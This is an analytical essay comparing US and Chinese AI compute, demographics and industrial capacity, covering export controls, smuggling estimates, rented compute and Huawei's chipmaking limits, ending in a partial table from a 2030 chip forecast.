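# Can a lead in AI chips make up for China's larger population and industrial base?

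## The claim and the gap it has to close

The United States and its allies hold most of the world's computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). China has about four times as many people as the United States and the largest manufacturing sector in the world. Economists and policy analysts disagree about whether the American advantage can make up for the Chinese one over the coming decades. Population affects much of what makes a state powerful, including labour supply, economic growth, technological capacity and military recruitment (Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues, *Population, Power, and Security*). A technology that could do the work of tens of millions of people would change the comparison between the two countries if one had much more of it than the other.

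### The case for chips

AI models do mental work, such as writing software, analysing data and planning. Each running copy needs chips, so a country's stock of chips limits how many copies can work at once. A company can build a data centre and fill it with chips in a few years, while a child born in 2026 will not start work until the 2040s. A country with far more chips than its rival can therefore add to its workforce without being limited by its birth rate.

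The fullest version of this argument is in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which treats AI systems as "virtual employees". RAND estimates that the United States has roughly ten times China's compute, so it could run about ten times as many of them, in fields from drug discovery to AI research itself. The advantage would then compound, because firms can reinvest what they gain. The Harvard economist Rogoff (2018) had already suggested that AI could turn China's abundant labour from an advantage into a handicap. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the argument most bluntly: "in the end, it all comes down to compute". It argues that Washington can further tighten China's supply of the best chips, because they come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on American and allied equipment.

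### What compute is

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. Chips differ greatly in power. RAND estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, a leading American chip in 2025, might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Analysts therefore convert chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the rated performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. This rating describes how fast a chip does arithmetic, but running a model also depends on how fast memory can supply the chip with data. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has a low rating but runs models well.

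Training makes a model; inference runs the finished model to do work. A country with few chips can still train an excellent model by giving one laboratory enough of them. RAND compares such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can make a flagship product but not in volume. Inference uses more compute with every user and every task, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that serving a model to millions of people over its lifetime can take more resources than building it. The near-equal quality of Chinese models is therefore weak evidence of how many AI workers China can run, though many people took it as proof that the chip lead had failed.

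CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also proposes compute as the main unit of US-China technological competition, but warns that national totals can mislead because the key question is whether China can concentrate enough chips. That is a good objection if the contest is over who trains the best model, but the national total is the right quantity for a claim about the size of a workforce.

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The United States began restricting the most advanced chipmaking machines in 2018 and AI chips in 2022, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have since added their own controls. Chinese firms have continued to obtain advanced chips and components throughout. Nvidia modified its chips slightly to stay within the first limits. Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to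 an AI chip, after news of coming restrictions got out. TSMC made about 3 million pieces of chip silicon for Huawei through a proxy company, which RAND estimates are equivalent to about 1 million H100 chips (H100e).

### The case for scale

The opposing argument is that technology spreads, while populations, factories and power stations take decades to build up. Weinberg makes this argument in *A U.S.-China tech tie is a big win for China*, starting from the fact that a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year, equals its population times its output per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States and about a quarter of the output per person, so the two economies are similar in size. China's output per person is low largely because much of its workforce does not yet use the best available technology. About 23 per cent of Chinese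 workers are in agriculture, against about 1.5 per cent of Americans. China could close the gap in output per person by using technology that already exists. If it had three times the American population and two-thirds of the American output per person, its economy would be twice as large as that of the United States.

Forecasters said similar things about Japan in the 1980s and were wrong. Weinberg answers that Japan's population peaked at less than half of America's, and that Japanese workers had already reached the technological frontier when growth stalled. The population point is sound, but the second point shows only that China has room to grow, and plenty of poor countries have had that room and not grown into it.

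The scale argument has already held for batteries. *Closing the Strategic Capital Gap* (Jaro, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Texas developed the lithium iron phosphate battery in the 1990s, and how the American start-up A123 Systems built a large factory for it with a $249 million federal grant. Demand grew too slowly, costs stayed high, and A123 went bankrupt in 2012. A Chinese group bought it the following year. The Chinese firm CATL scaled up the same chemistry, and China now makes nearly 80 per cent of the world's electric-vehicle battery cells. ITIF's *US "National Power Industries" Are in Deep Jeopardy* argues more generally that production matters as much as innovation, and that each lost industry is harder to recover than the last.

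Some people accept the whole argument about AI workers but still expect it to favour China. In *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, an interview with the economist Arthur Kroeber, Dwarkesh Patel reasons that China will make chips as good as the H100 within five to ten years, after which electricity will decide how many "AI people" a country can run. Kroeber says China adds about as much power supply each year as France or Britain has in total. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a chip with a quarter of the efficiency is competitive for inference wherever power costs less than a quarter as much. That is true only of the electricity bill. The argument leaves out the price of the extra chips and assumes China can make enough of them, which is the point in dispute. For now, China seems to be short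 of chips rather than electricity. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80 per cent of Chinese data centres may sit idle, and says China can put up buildings and power lines faster than it can install advanced servers.

Kroeber thinks the United States has an edge for a different reason. In his view, most of the economic benefit will come from applications built on the models, and American firms can try these out in most of the world, while Chinese firms work in a more closed market.

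The two camps therefore disagree more about timing and bottlenecks than about what AI can do. The argument that a chip lead can offset China's size depends on the lead lasting long enough to matter and on mental work being what limits output. If China catches up in chips within a decade, or if factories and energy limit output more than mental work does, the argument for China's scale is stronger.

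### The size of the gap

China had 1,404.89 million people at the end of 2025, 725.04 million of them in work, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). To compare the two countries using a single source, *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, which reproduces United Nations figures, gives 2026 populations of 1,412.9 million for China and 349.0 million for the United States, a ratio of 4.0 to 1.

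The ratio for people of working age is higher. Weinberg, in *China has a major working-age population advantage through at least 2075*, gives 983 million in China against 223 million in the United States, or 4.4 to 1. Mismatched definitions are a common source of error. The Chinese statistical office publishes a figure of 851 million, which covers ages 16 to 59, while international sources normally count ages 15 to 64. Comparing the Chinese office's figure with an American one for ages 15 to 64 would lower the ratio by about 13 per cent only because the age ranges differ.

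Which country has the larger GDP depends on how it is measured. At market exchange rates, the United States is well ahead. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts for 2026 of $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China, about a quarter and a sixth of the world total. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) applies one set of prices to both countries, so a haircut or a tonne of steel counts the same in either. On that basis China is ahead, with $41.2 trillion to $30.8 trillion in the World Bank figures that DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* cites. Measured against the world total in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), China produces about 20 per cent of world output and the United States about 15 per cent.

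Market exchange rates are better for estimating what a country can buy abroad, such as oil or foreign chips, while purchasing power parity (PPP) is better for estimating what it can make and whom it can hire at home. Whether AI chips can make up for China's larger population and industrial base is mostly a question of domestic production and labor, so PPP is the sensible default, with the market-rate figure as a check.

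The gap is wider in manufacturing. Jaro puts China's share of world manufacturing volume at 35 per cent, three times the American share. China's share would be somewhat smaller if measured by value added, which subtracts the parts and materials that factories buy.

China also generated 10,575 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 4.8 per cent more than the year before, and Kroeber puts its generating capacity at more than double America's. Capacity overstates China's position, because solar panels generate nothing at night. They made up 31 per cent of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied 11 per cent of the year's electricity.

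### How the yardstick changes the answer

The political scientist Michael Beckley objects to total GDP as a measure of power because a large population consumes a lot as well as producing a lot, and a government can only use what is left over. He instead multiplies GDP by GDP per person. If *Y* is GDP and *N* is population, the score is *Y* × (*Y*/*N*), or *Y*²/*N*. In the 2026 figures at market rates, the American economy is 1.51 times China's and the Chinese population is 4.05 times America's, so the American score is 1.51² × 4.05, or about 9.3 times the Chinese one. At PPP the lead falls to about 2.3 times, so the United States has no gap to close on Beckley's measure at either set of rates.

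Under Beckley's formula, however, an extra person raises a country's score only if that person produces more than half the national average. A conscript or a low-paid welder may produce less than that and still be very useful in a war. An AI worker adds to output without adding to the population, so if AI raised American GDP by 10 per cent, the American score would rise by 21 per cent. The measure therefore favours the claim that a lead in AI can make up for China's size.

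Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, and Rush Doshi, a former White House official, accept that China is larger in scale than the United States and propose counting US allies on the American side. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the combined 2024 population of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, Canada and Australia at 722 million. By this rough count, China's population advantage falls from four to one to about two to one. Allies make an even bigger difference to economic output. By Voronoi's figures, the United States, China, Germany and Japan produce about half the world's GDP, which implies roughly $10 trillion for Germany and Japan together. Adding only those two to the United States gives about twice China's output at market rates.

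| Yardstick | United States | China | China relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 2026 | 349 million | 1,413 million | 4.0 |
| Working-age population, mid-2020s | 223 million | 983 million | 4.4 |
| Share of world manufacturing volume | about 12% | 35% | 3 |
| GDP at PPP, 2025 | $30.8 trillion | $41.2 trillion | 1.3 |
| GDP at market rates, 2026 | $32.6 trillion | $21.6 trillion | 0.66 |
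| GDP × GDP per person, at PPP | | | 0.44 |
| GDP × GDP per person, at market rates | | | 0.11 |
| Population, US with six allies, 2024 | 722 million | 1,421 million | 2.0 |

Adding up allied totals only makes sense if the allies act together. Weinberg grants that alliances could offset China's numbers, but only with joint science, supply chains and procurement, which they have not achieved at the necessary scale. Allies cooperate more in AI hardware. According to JPMorganChase, Taiwan leads in advanced chip fabrication, the Netherlands in lithography and Japan in wafers and chemicals, while South Korea is a leader in memory. An analyst can easily count allied chips but only American people, so a comparison that includes the allies' compute must also include their populations and factories.

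### A shrinking Chinese workforce

These ratios describe the mid-2020s, but the claim concerns decades. China recorded 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, and 23 per cent of its people were 60 or older. The United Nations projects 1.26 billion people in China and 381 million in the United States in 2050, a ratio of 3.3. For 2100 it projects 633 million and 421 million, a ratio of 1.5. The projected working-age ratio falls to 3.2 in 2050 and 2.0 in 2075. With the six allies, the American side would have more people than China by 2100, about 759 million to 639 million.

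The figures for 2050 are much more reliable than those for 2100, because nearly everyone who will be of working age in 2050 is already alive, whereas the workforce of 2100 depends on future births. The United Nations projections give a 50 per cent chance that China will lose more than half its population by 2100 (Sun, *South China Morning Post*, 2024). The US projection is also uncertain. The United Nations expects the US population to be still growing at the end of the century, while the US Census Bureau expects it to decline eventually, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Population Estimates and Projections Through 2100* (2026). The 2024 projections remain the latest full set on the UN Population Division's website.

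As China's workforce shrinks, the number of AI workers that the United States would need falls with each decade. But Weinberg, quoting the economics writer Noah Smith, cautions that ageing will probably not cause China significant problems until the second half of the century. China can also use AI to replace its own missing workers. AI workers can close the American gap only if they are good substitutes for people, and in that case they also relieve China's labour shortage. It is therefore inconsistent to assume that AI lifts the limit on American labour while ageing still holds China back. The United States benefits only to the extent that its AI workforce exceeds China's.

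### Worked example: output per worker

Total output equals the number of workers times output per worker. For the two totals to be equal, American output per worker has to exceed the Chinese figure by the same factor by which Chinese workers outnumber American ones. Taking people of working age as the workers:

- In the mid-2020s: 983 million ÷ 223 million = 4.4
- In 2050: 745 million ÷ 232 million = 3.2

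At purchasing power parity, the United States produces about $138,000 a year per person of working age and China about $42,000, a ratio of 3.3. The ratio would have to be 4.4 for the United States to match China's total output, which means raising American output by 34 per cent. If the ratio stayed at 3.3, the decline in China's workforce would close the gap by 2050 without any gains from AI.

Chinese output per worker is unlikely to stay at its current fraction of the American level. It rose by 6.1 per cent in 2025, according to official figures. To reach half the American level by 2050, it would have to grow about two percentage points a year faster than America's.

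| Chinese output per worker in 2050, as a share of the US level | Chinese total output relative to US |
|---|---|
| 30% (as in 2025) | 0.97 |
| 40% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 67% | 2.1 |

The 50 per cent row is a reasonable central case, though the choice is a judgement and the range around it is wide. On that row, the United States needs a further 61 per cent of output by 2050, equivalent to about 140 million more working-age people at average American productivity. This figure is net of any gain AI brings China, so if AI raised Chinese output by 30 per cent over the same period, American output would have to rise by about 109 per cent (1.3 × 1.61 = 2.09).

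The most common mistake is to calculate the productivity ratio at market exchange rates, because the result mostly reflects low Chinese prices and the exchange rate. Calculated this way, the ratio is 6.7, and the United States already seems to have more than it needs.

### Three tests of an offset

People who say that chips can "offset" China's size may mean any of three things, each of which calls for different evidence. The simplest is that chips would let the United States match China's total output, measured by GDP at PPP, and keep matching it. The worked example covers this meaning. Whether the United States can do this depends on how many AI workers the chips can run, how much each adds to output, and how much of the same benefit China gets.

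Faster innovation is a separate test, since a smaller economy can still be more inventive. AI workers should help here soonest, because much of research is mental work. But according to Jaro, China leads in research and development in 66 of 74 tracked technology areas. Weinberg also points out that research budgets tend to follow GDP, so a country that falls far behind in total output will find it hard to stay ahead in invention unless AI makes research much cheaper. Even staying ahead in invention would not guarantee industrial success, since the United States led in inventing battery technology but lost the industry.

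The hardest test is matching China's capacity to fight and resupply a long war. That capacity depends on how quickly each side can replace the ships, munitions and trained people it loses, and so on the factories, materials and energy that already exist when the fighting starts. China processes 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that many weapons need, and a larger American GDP would not change that during a war. Much of that GDP is in services such as finance and health care, which a government cannot quickly switch to making weapons.

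## Measuring the compute lead

RAND estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, while AI Futures Project puts the lead at five to one. Figures in *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, imply a lead of anywhere from 7 to one to more than 25 to one, depending on which figure is used. The analysts disagree more about which chips to count than about how many exist.

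### What each ratio counts

An analyst can assign a chip to the country where it is located, the country of the firm that owns it, or the country of the people who use it. By location, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, a US lead of about 7 to 1. By ownership, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent, a lead of nearly 14 to 1. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. The location figures come partly from customs records, which may include some of them.

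Chip use is the hardest of the three to observe. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so when a Chinese firm rents an American company's servers in Malaysia, the compute counts as American.

Some estimates start from lists of individual supercomputers instead of chip sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a list that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world performance, but treats the split between countries as broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) is more cautious and regards the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Such lists will overstate the American lead if Chinese operators disclose less than American ones.

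The measured lead also depends heavily on whether the measure is accumulated stock or yearly production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The gap between the United States and China may differ from this gap between two companies, because Nvidia sells to much of the world, Google designs its own chips, and China has smaller chipmakers as well as imports.

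Production still matters because most of the stock is recent. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold was sold in the past twelve months. As a result, the stock ratio soon follows the production ratio, and a compute ratio is of little use without a date.

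Nearly all these figures use rated performance, which Epoch AI measures in 8-bit operations per second. These ratings particularly undervalue the H20, which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, considers arguably better than the H100 at running models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts the roughly 1.5 million H20s China bought to 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. If each H20 counted as one H100, these purchases alone would exceed ChinaTalk's total for all of China's legal imports and domestically made chips.

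Other errors in the ratings make China look stronger than it is. Epoch AI says the software for Chinese chips is bug-prone and poorly documented, so developers probably get less of the rated performance out of them. The newest American chips have also improved more than their ratings suggest, and China has relatively few of them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models on tasks with many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6 times. A ratio based on inference alone could therefore be higher or lower than the ratio based on ratings, but nobody has yet published a good estimate of it for the two countries.

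### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese firms own or can use:

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

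The world total was about 20 million H100e, so China had access to about a seventh of it. A second ChinaTalk writer, who had not seen the first count, estimated China's compute from what its models need for training and inference, and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, though ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

Foreign suppliers contribute more to this total than the table shows. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese-designed chips, and RAND estimates that Huawei obtained more than that in silicon from TSMC through a proxy. Much of the "domestic" compute may therefore depend on Taiwanese manufacturing.

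### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

Before October 2022, Chinese firms bought nearly 200,000 A100s, then Nvidia's best chip. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The chip limits covered arithmetic performance and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia slowed the connections, left arithmetic performance roughly unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, each with about the rated performance of an H100.

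BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. In April 2025 the United States required licences for the H20 as well, and Nvidia reported no H20 sales in China in its quarter to July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025. Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

In January 2026 the US government likewise opened the way for sales of a better chip, Nvidia's H200, by publishing BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that exports under the rule must not divert chips from American customers, but that BIS gave no method for judging whether they do. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically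 until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same rated performance as an H100, so a sale of that size would also exceed ChinaTalk's total for China from all sources.

The sales had stalled by June. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Beijing was by then encouraging firms to use domestic chips. The brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40 per cent in 2025 to about 8 per cent in 2026. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply, so Beijing was giving up compute in the short run to build its own chip industry. Because this policy also contributes to the compute gap, relaxing American controls would shrink the gap less than if the controls were its only cause.

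### Smuggling

There are no public sales figures for smuggled chips, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total using both the chips that leave legitimate supply chains and the chips on sale in China.

On the supply side, Epoch AI compiled allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, totalling about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of this total. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could locate about 86,000 of them.

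Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected. For this assumption, it drew on the detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

Epoch AI estimated smuggling from the selling end by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It estimated that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, it reached a median of 700,000 H100e. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

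The overlap between the two results is weaker support than it looks, because both depend on guesses with very wide ranges. If investigators detect 10 per cent of smuggling, the true total is eight times what it would be if they detect 80 per cent. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is also not independent, because it builds on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's dealer model draws on the same work.

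Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia but less reason to mislabel them on arrival, because selling these chips is legal in China. At the price implied by the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, which is plausible for one route out of a total of several hundred thousand. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

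The April 2026 estimate may be too low. A headline shown alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion of Nvidia sales to China linked to a businesswoman whom investigators interviewed in the Megaspeed case. But some of those chips may have stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to rent.

### Renting chips abroad

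Chinese firms can use advanced chips without importing them, and until November 2026 this was generally legal. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing time over a network did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2025) describes a case the *Wall Street Journal* uncovered, in which Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home.

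Rented compute is the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and one of the least certain. The estimate is the sum of known projects, including a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving the Chinese company ByteDance and the American company Oracle, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

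ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese firms can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems too pessimistic. Training depends on fast connections between the chips inside a data centre, and a short delay between the engineers and the data centre matters little over a run that lasts weeks. The engineers in Malaysia avoided the delay by carrying the data with them.

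BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, to stop firms from getting round the limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

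BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes only about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers based in the United States.

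Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That should eventually give the US government the data that ChinaTalk lacked. The number of licences BIS grants and how well it enforces the rule will determine how much of their roughly one million H100e of rented compute Chinese firms can keep.

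### How a smaller total can support a frontier model

AI Futures Project estimates how far China could make up for having fewer AI chips by concentrating them. It puts the 2024 shares of the world's advanced AI chips at 75 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China and 10 per cent for everyone else. In its scenario, China pools two-thirds of its share in one national project, which then has 10 per cent of world compute. American chips stay divided among competing firms, and the largest American project has 15 to 20 per cent. The American lead is therefore 5 to 1 between the countries but only 1.5 or 2 to 1 between their largest projects.

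More recent figures make the argument look stronger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100e of compute, less than a tenth of the world total, and concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the developers of the most advanced models. Google owns about 5 million H100e but rents part of it to other companies and uses another part for search and advertising. Two-thirds of the chips inside China would provide about 1.2 million H100e, or 70 per cent of OpenAI's total.

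Pooling two-thirds of China's AI chips would be difficult. The chips belong to many companies and come from several makers with different software, and all other Chinese users would have to share the remaining third. AI Futures Project describes its scenario as generous to China, and the largest Chinese sites do not yet suggest concentration on that scale.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia from company disclosures and satellite images of its cooling equipment. The site grew from 19,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's current capacity. Horinger is about two years behind the largest AI data centres, since Epoch AI puts the record in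 August 2024 at 80,000 H100e. That record has since doubled about every seven months.

A company can train a large model without the world's largest data centre. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If those were Huawei's Ascend 910B or 910C, the cluster had the computing power of only 17,000 to 38,000 Nvidia H100s. Chips in a training run cannot do other work at the same time, so a country that concentrates its compute on training gets a better model but has fewer AI workers until the run ends.

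### Worked example: one set of data, several ratios

If the world had 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's location share of 72 per cent would put 14.4 million of them in the United States. The figure is approximate because the share also covers chips delivered in 2026.

Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China has about 1.2 million H100e of legally imported and domestic chips. Smuggled chips add 0.66 million at the median estimate, and rented chips add 1.03 million by ChinaTalk's estimate.

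| What is counted | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and domestic chips | 14.4 | 1.2 | 12 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 14.4 | 1.86 | 7.7 |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 14.4 | 2.89 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI against two-thirds of the chips in China | 1.7 | 1.24 | 1.4 |
| Colossus 2 against Horinger, 2026 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 14 |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | | | over 25 |

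Smuggling seems to explain most of the difference between Epoch AI's two figures for China's share. Legal and domestic chips make up 6 per cent of the world stock in this example, and adding smuggled chips raises the share to 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent in the location data. Even if smuggling reached the upper estimate of 1.6 million H100e, the United States would still have about five times as much compute within its borders as China.

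A common mistake is to count the two sides differently. For example, an estimate might credit the United States with every chip its firms own, including those they rent to Chinese customers, but credit China only with chips on its own soil. Another mistake is to count allied chips on the American side without saying so. If allies held all of the 18 per cent of world compute that neither the United States nor China holds, including it would raise the lead from 7:1 to 9:1.

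The best way to estimate each country's AI workers is to count the chips inside its borders, regardless of who owns them or how they arrived. The ratio of US to Chinese chips is 7.7 using the inputs above and 7.2 using Epoch AI's location data, so 7 to 1 is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 5 to 12. This corresponds to about 14 million H100e in the United States and 2 million in China at the end of 2025. The central estimate excludes chips that China rents abroad because Washington can cut off access to them, and the November 2026 rule is a first step towards doing so. If BIS grants licences freely, 5 to 1 will be more accurate.

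## Forecasting how long the compute lead will last

At the end of 2025, the United States had about seven times as much compute within its borders as China. This ratio soon follows the ratio of chip production, so forecasting the lead mainly means forecasting chip production and how many chips China can import.

Analysts often state the lead in years, which can be misleading because the ratio between American and Chinese output also depends on how fast output grows. If American output multiplies by *g* each year and Chinese output follows the same path *L* years later, the ratio is *g* to the power *L*. A four-year lag therefore means a ratio of 39 to 1 if output grows 2.5-fold a year, but only 2.4 to 1 if it grows by 25 per cent a year. If American growth slowed, China could lose most of its disadvantage in quantity while staying four years behind.

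### Where Chinese chipmaking falls short

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. Both sit on an interposer, a base layer whose fine wiring connects them. A manufacturer can make the package more powerful by printing smaller transistors, enlarging each die or adding more dies, and these gains multiply.

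China's most lasting disadvantage is in transistor size. Chipmakers print transistors with light, and the most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints each fine layer in several passes, which is slow and expensive. According to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026), the Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged this dependence on older machines in October 2026 and said that Chinese teams were still trying to build EUV machines.

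Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips reaches 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because Chinese EUV machines probably won't arrive before then.

SMIC also has trouble with yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land at random, so the chance that a die has no defects falls exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's illustration, a process that yields 70 per cent on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12 per cent on an AI die of 800 square millimetres. This probably explains why Huawei shrank its dies. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, depends more on SMIC and has two dies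 of about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in the illustration, that change would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent.

Memory is the tightest limit for now. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had produced very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the start of 2026. Chinese firms relied on smuggled memory and a stockpile of about 13 million foreign stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out during 2026. Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage. One version, the 950PR, uses cheaper, slower memory and is meant for processing a model's input. The 950DT has HBM and is better at generating output, which requires the chip to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

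Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, an optimistic consultancy report, estimates that Chinese memory is one generation behind, while Epoch AI estimates two. This difference matters less than the number of stacks CXMT can make, since even an up-to-date design is of little use in small quantities.

China is stronger in packaging. Foreign chip companies have sent their assembly work to Chinese firms for decades, and China can still import most of the tools for joining one die to another.

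### Software and models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei's software for programming its chips, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

More recent evidence is better for Huawei. If Meituan trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, Chinese hardware can now support large training runs. DeepSeek also seems willing to try again. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That would be half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but only about 80,000 H100e.

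A successful training run is good evidence of chip quality, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without failing, but it shows little about how many AI workers China can run.

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, while data travelling between distant chips in Huawei's system passes through shared links that can become congested. Epoch AI considers connecting chips the area where Huawei is most competitive, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well the system performs.

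### Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

Epoch AI published the most detailed public forecast in September 2026. It starts from memory, asking how many Ascend chips each source could support in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
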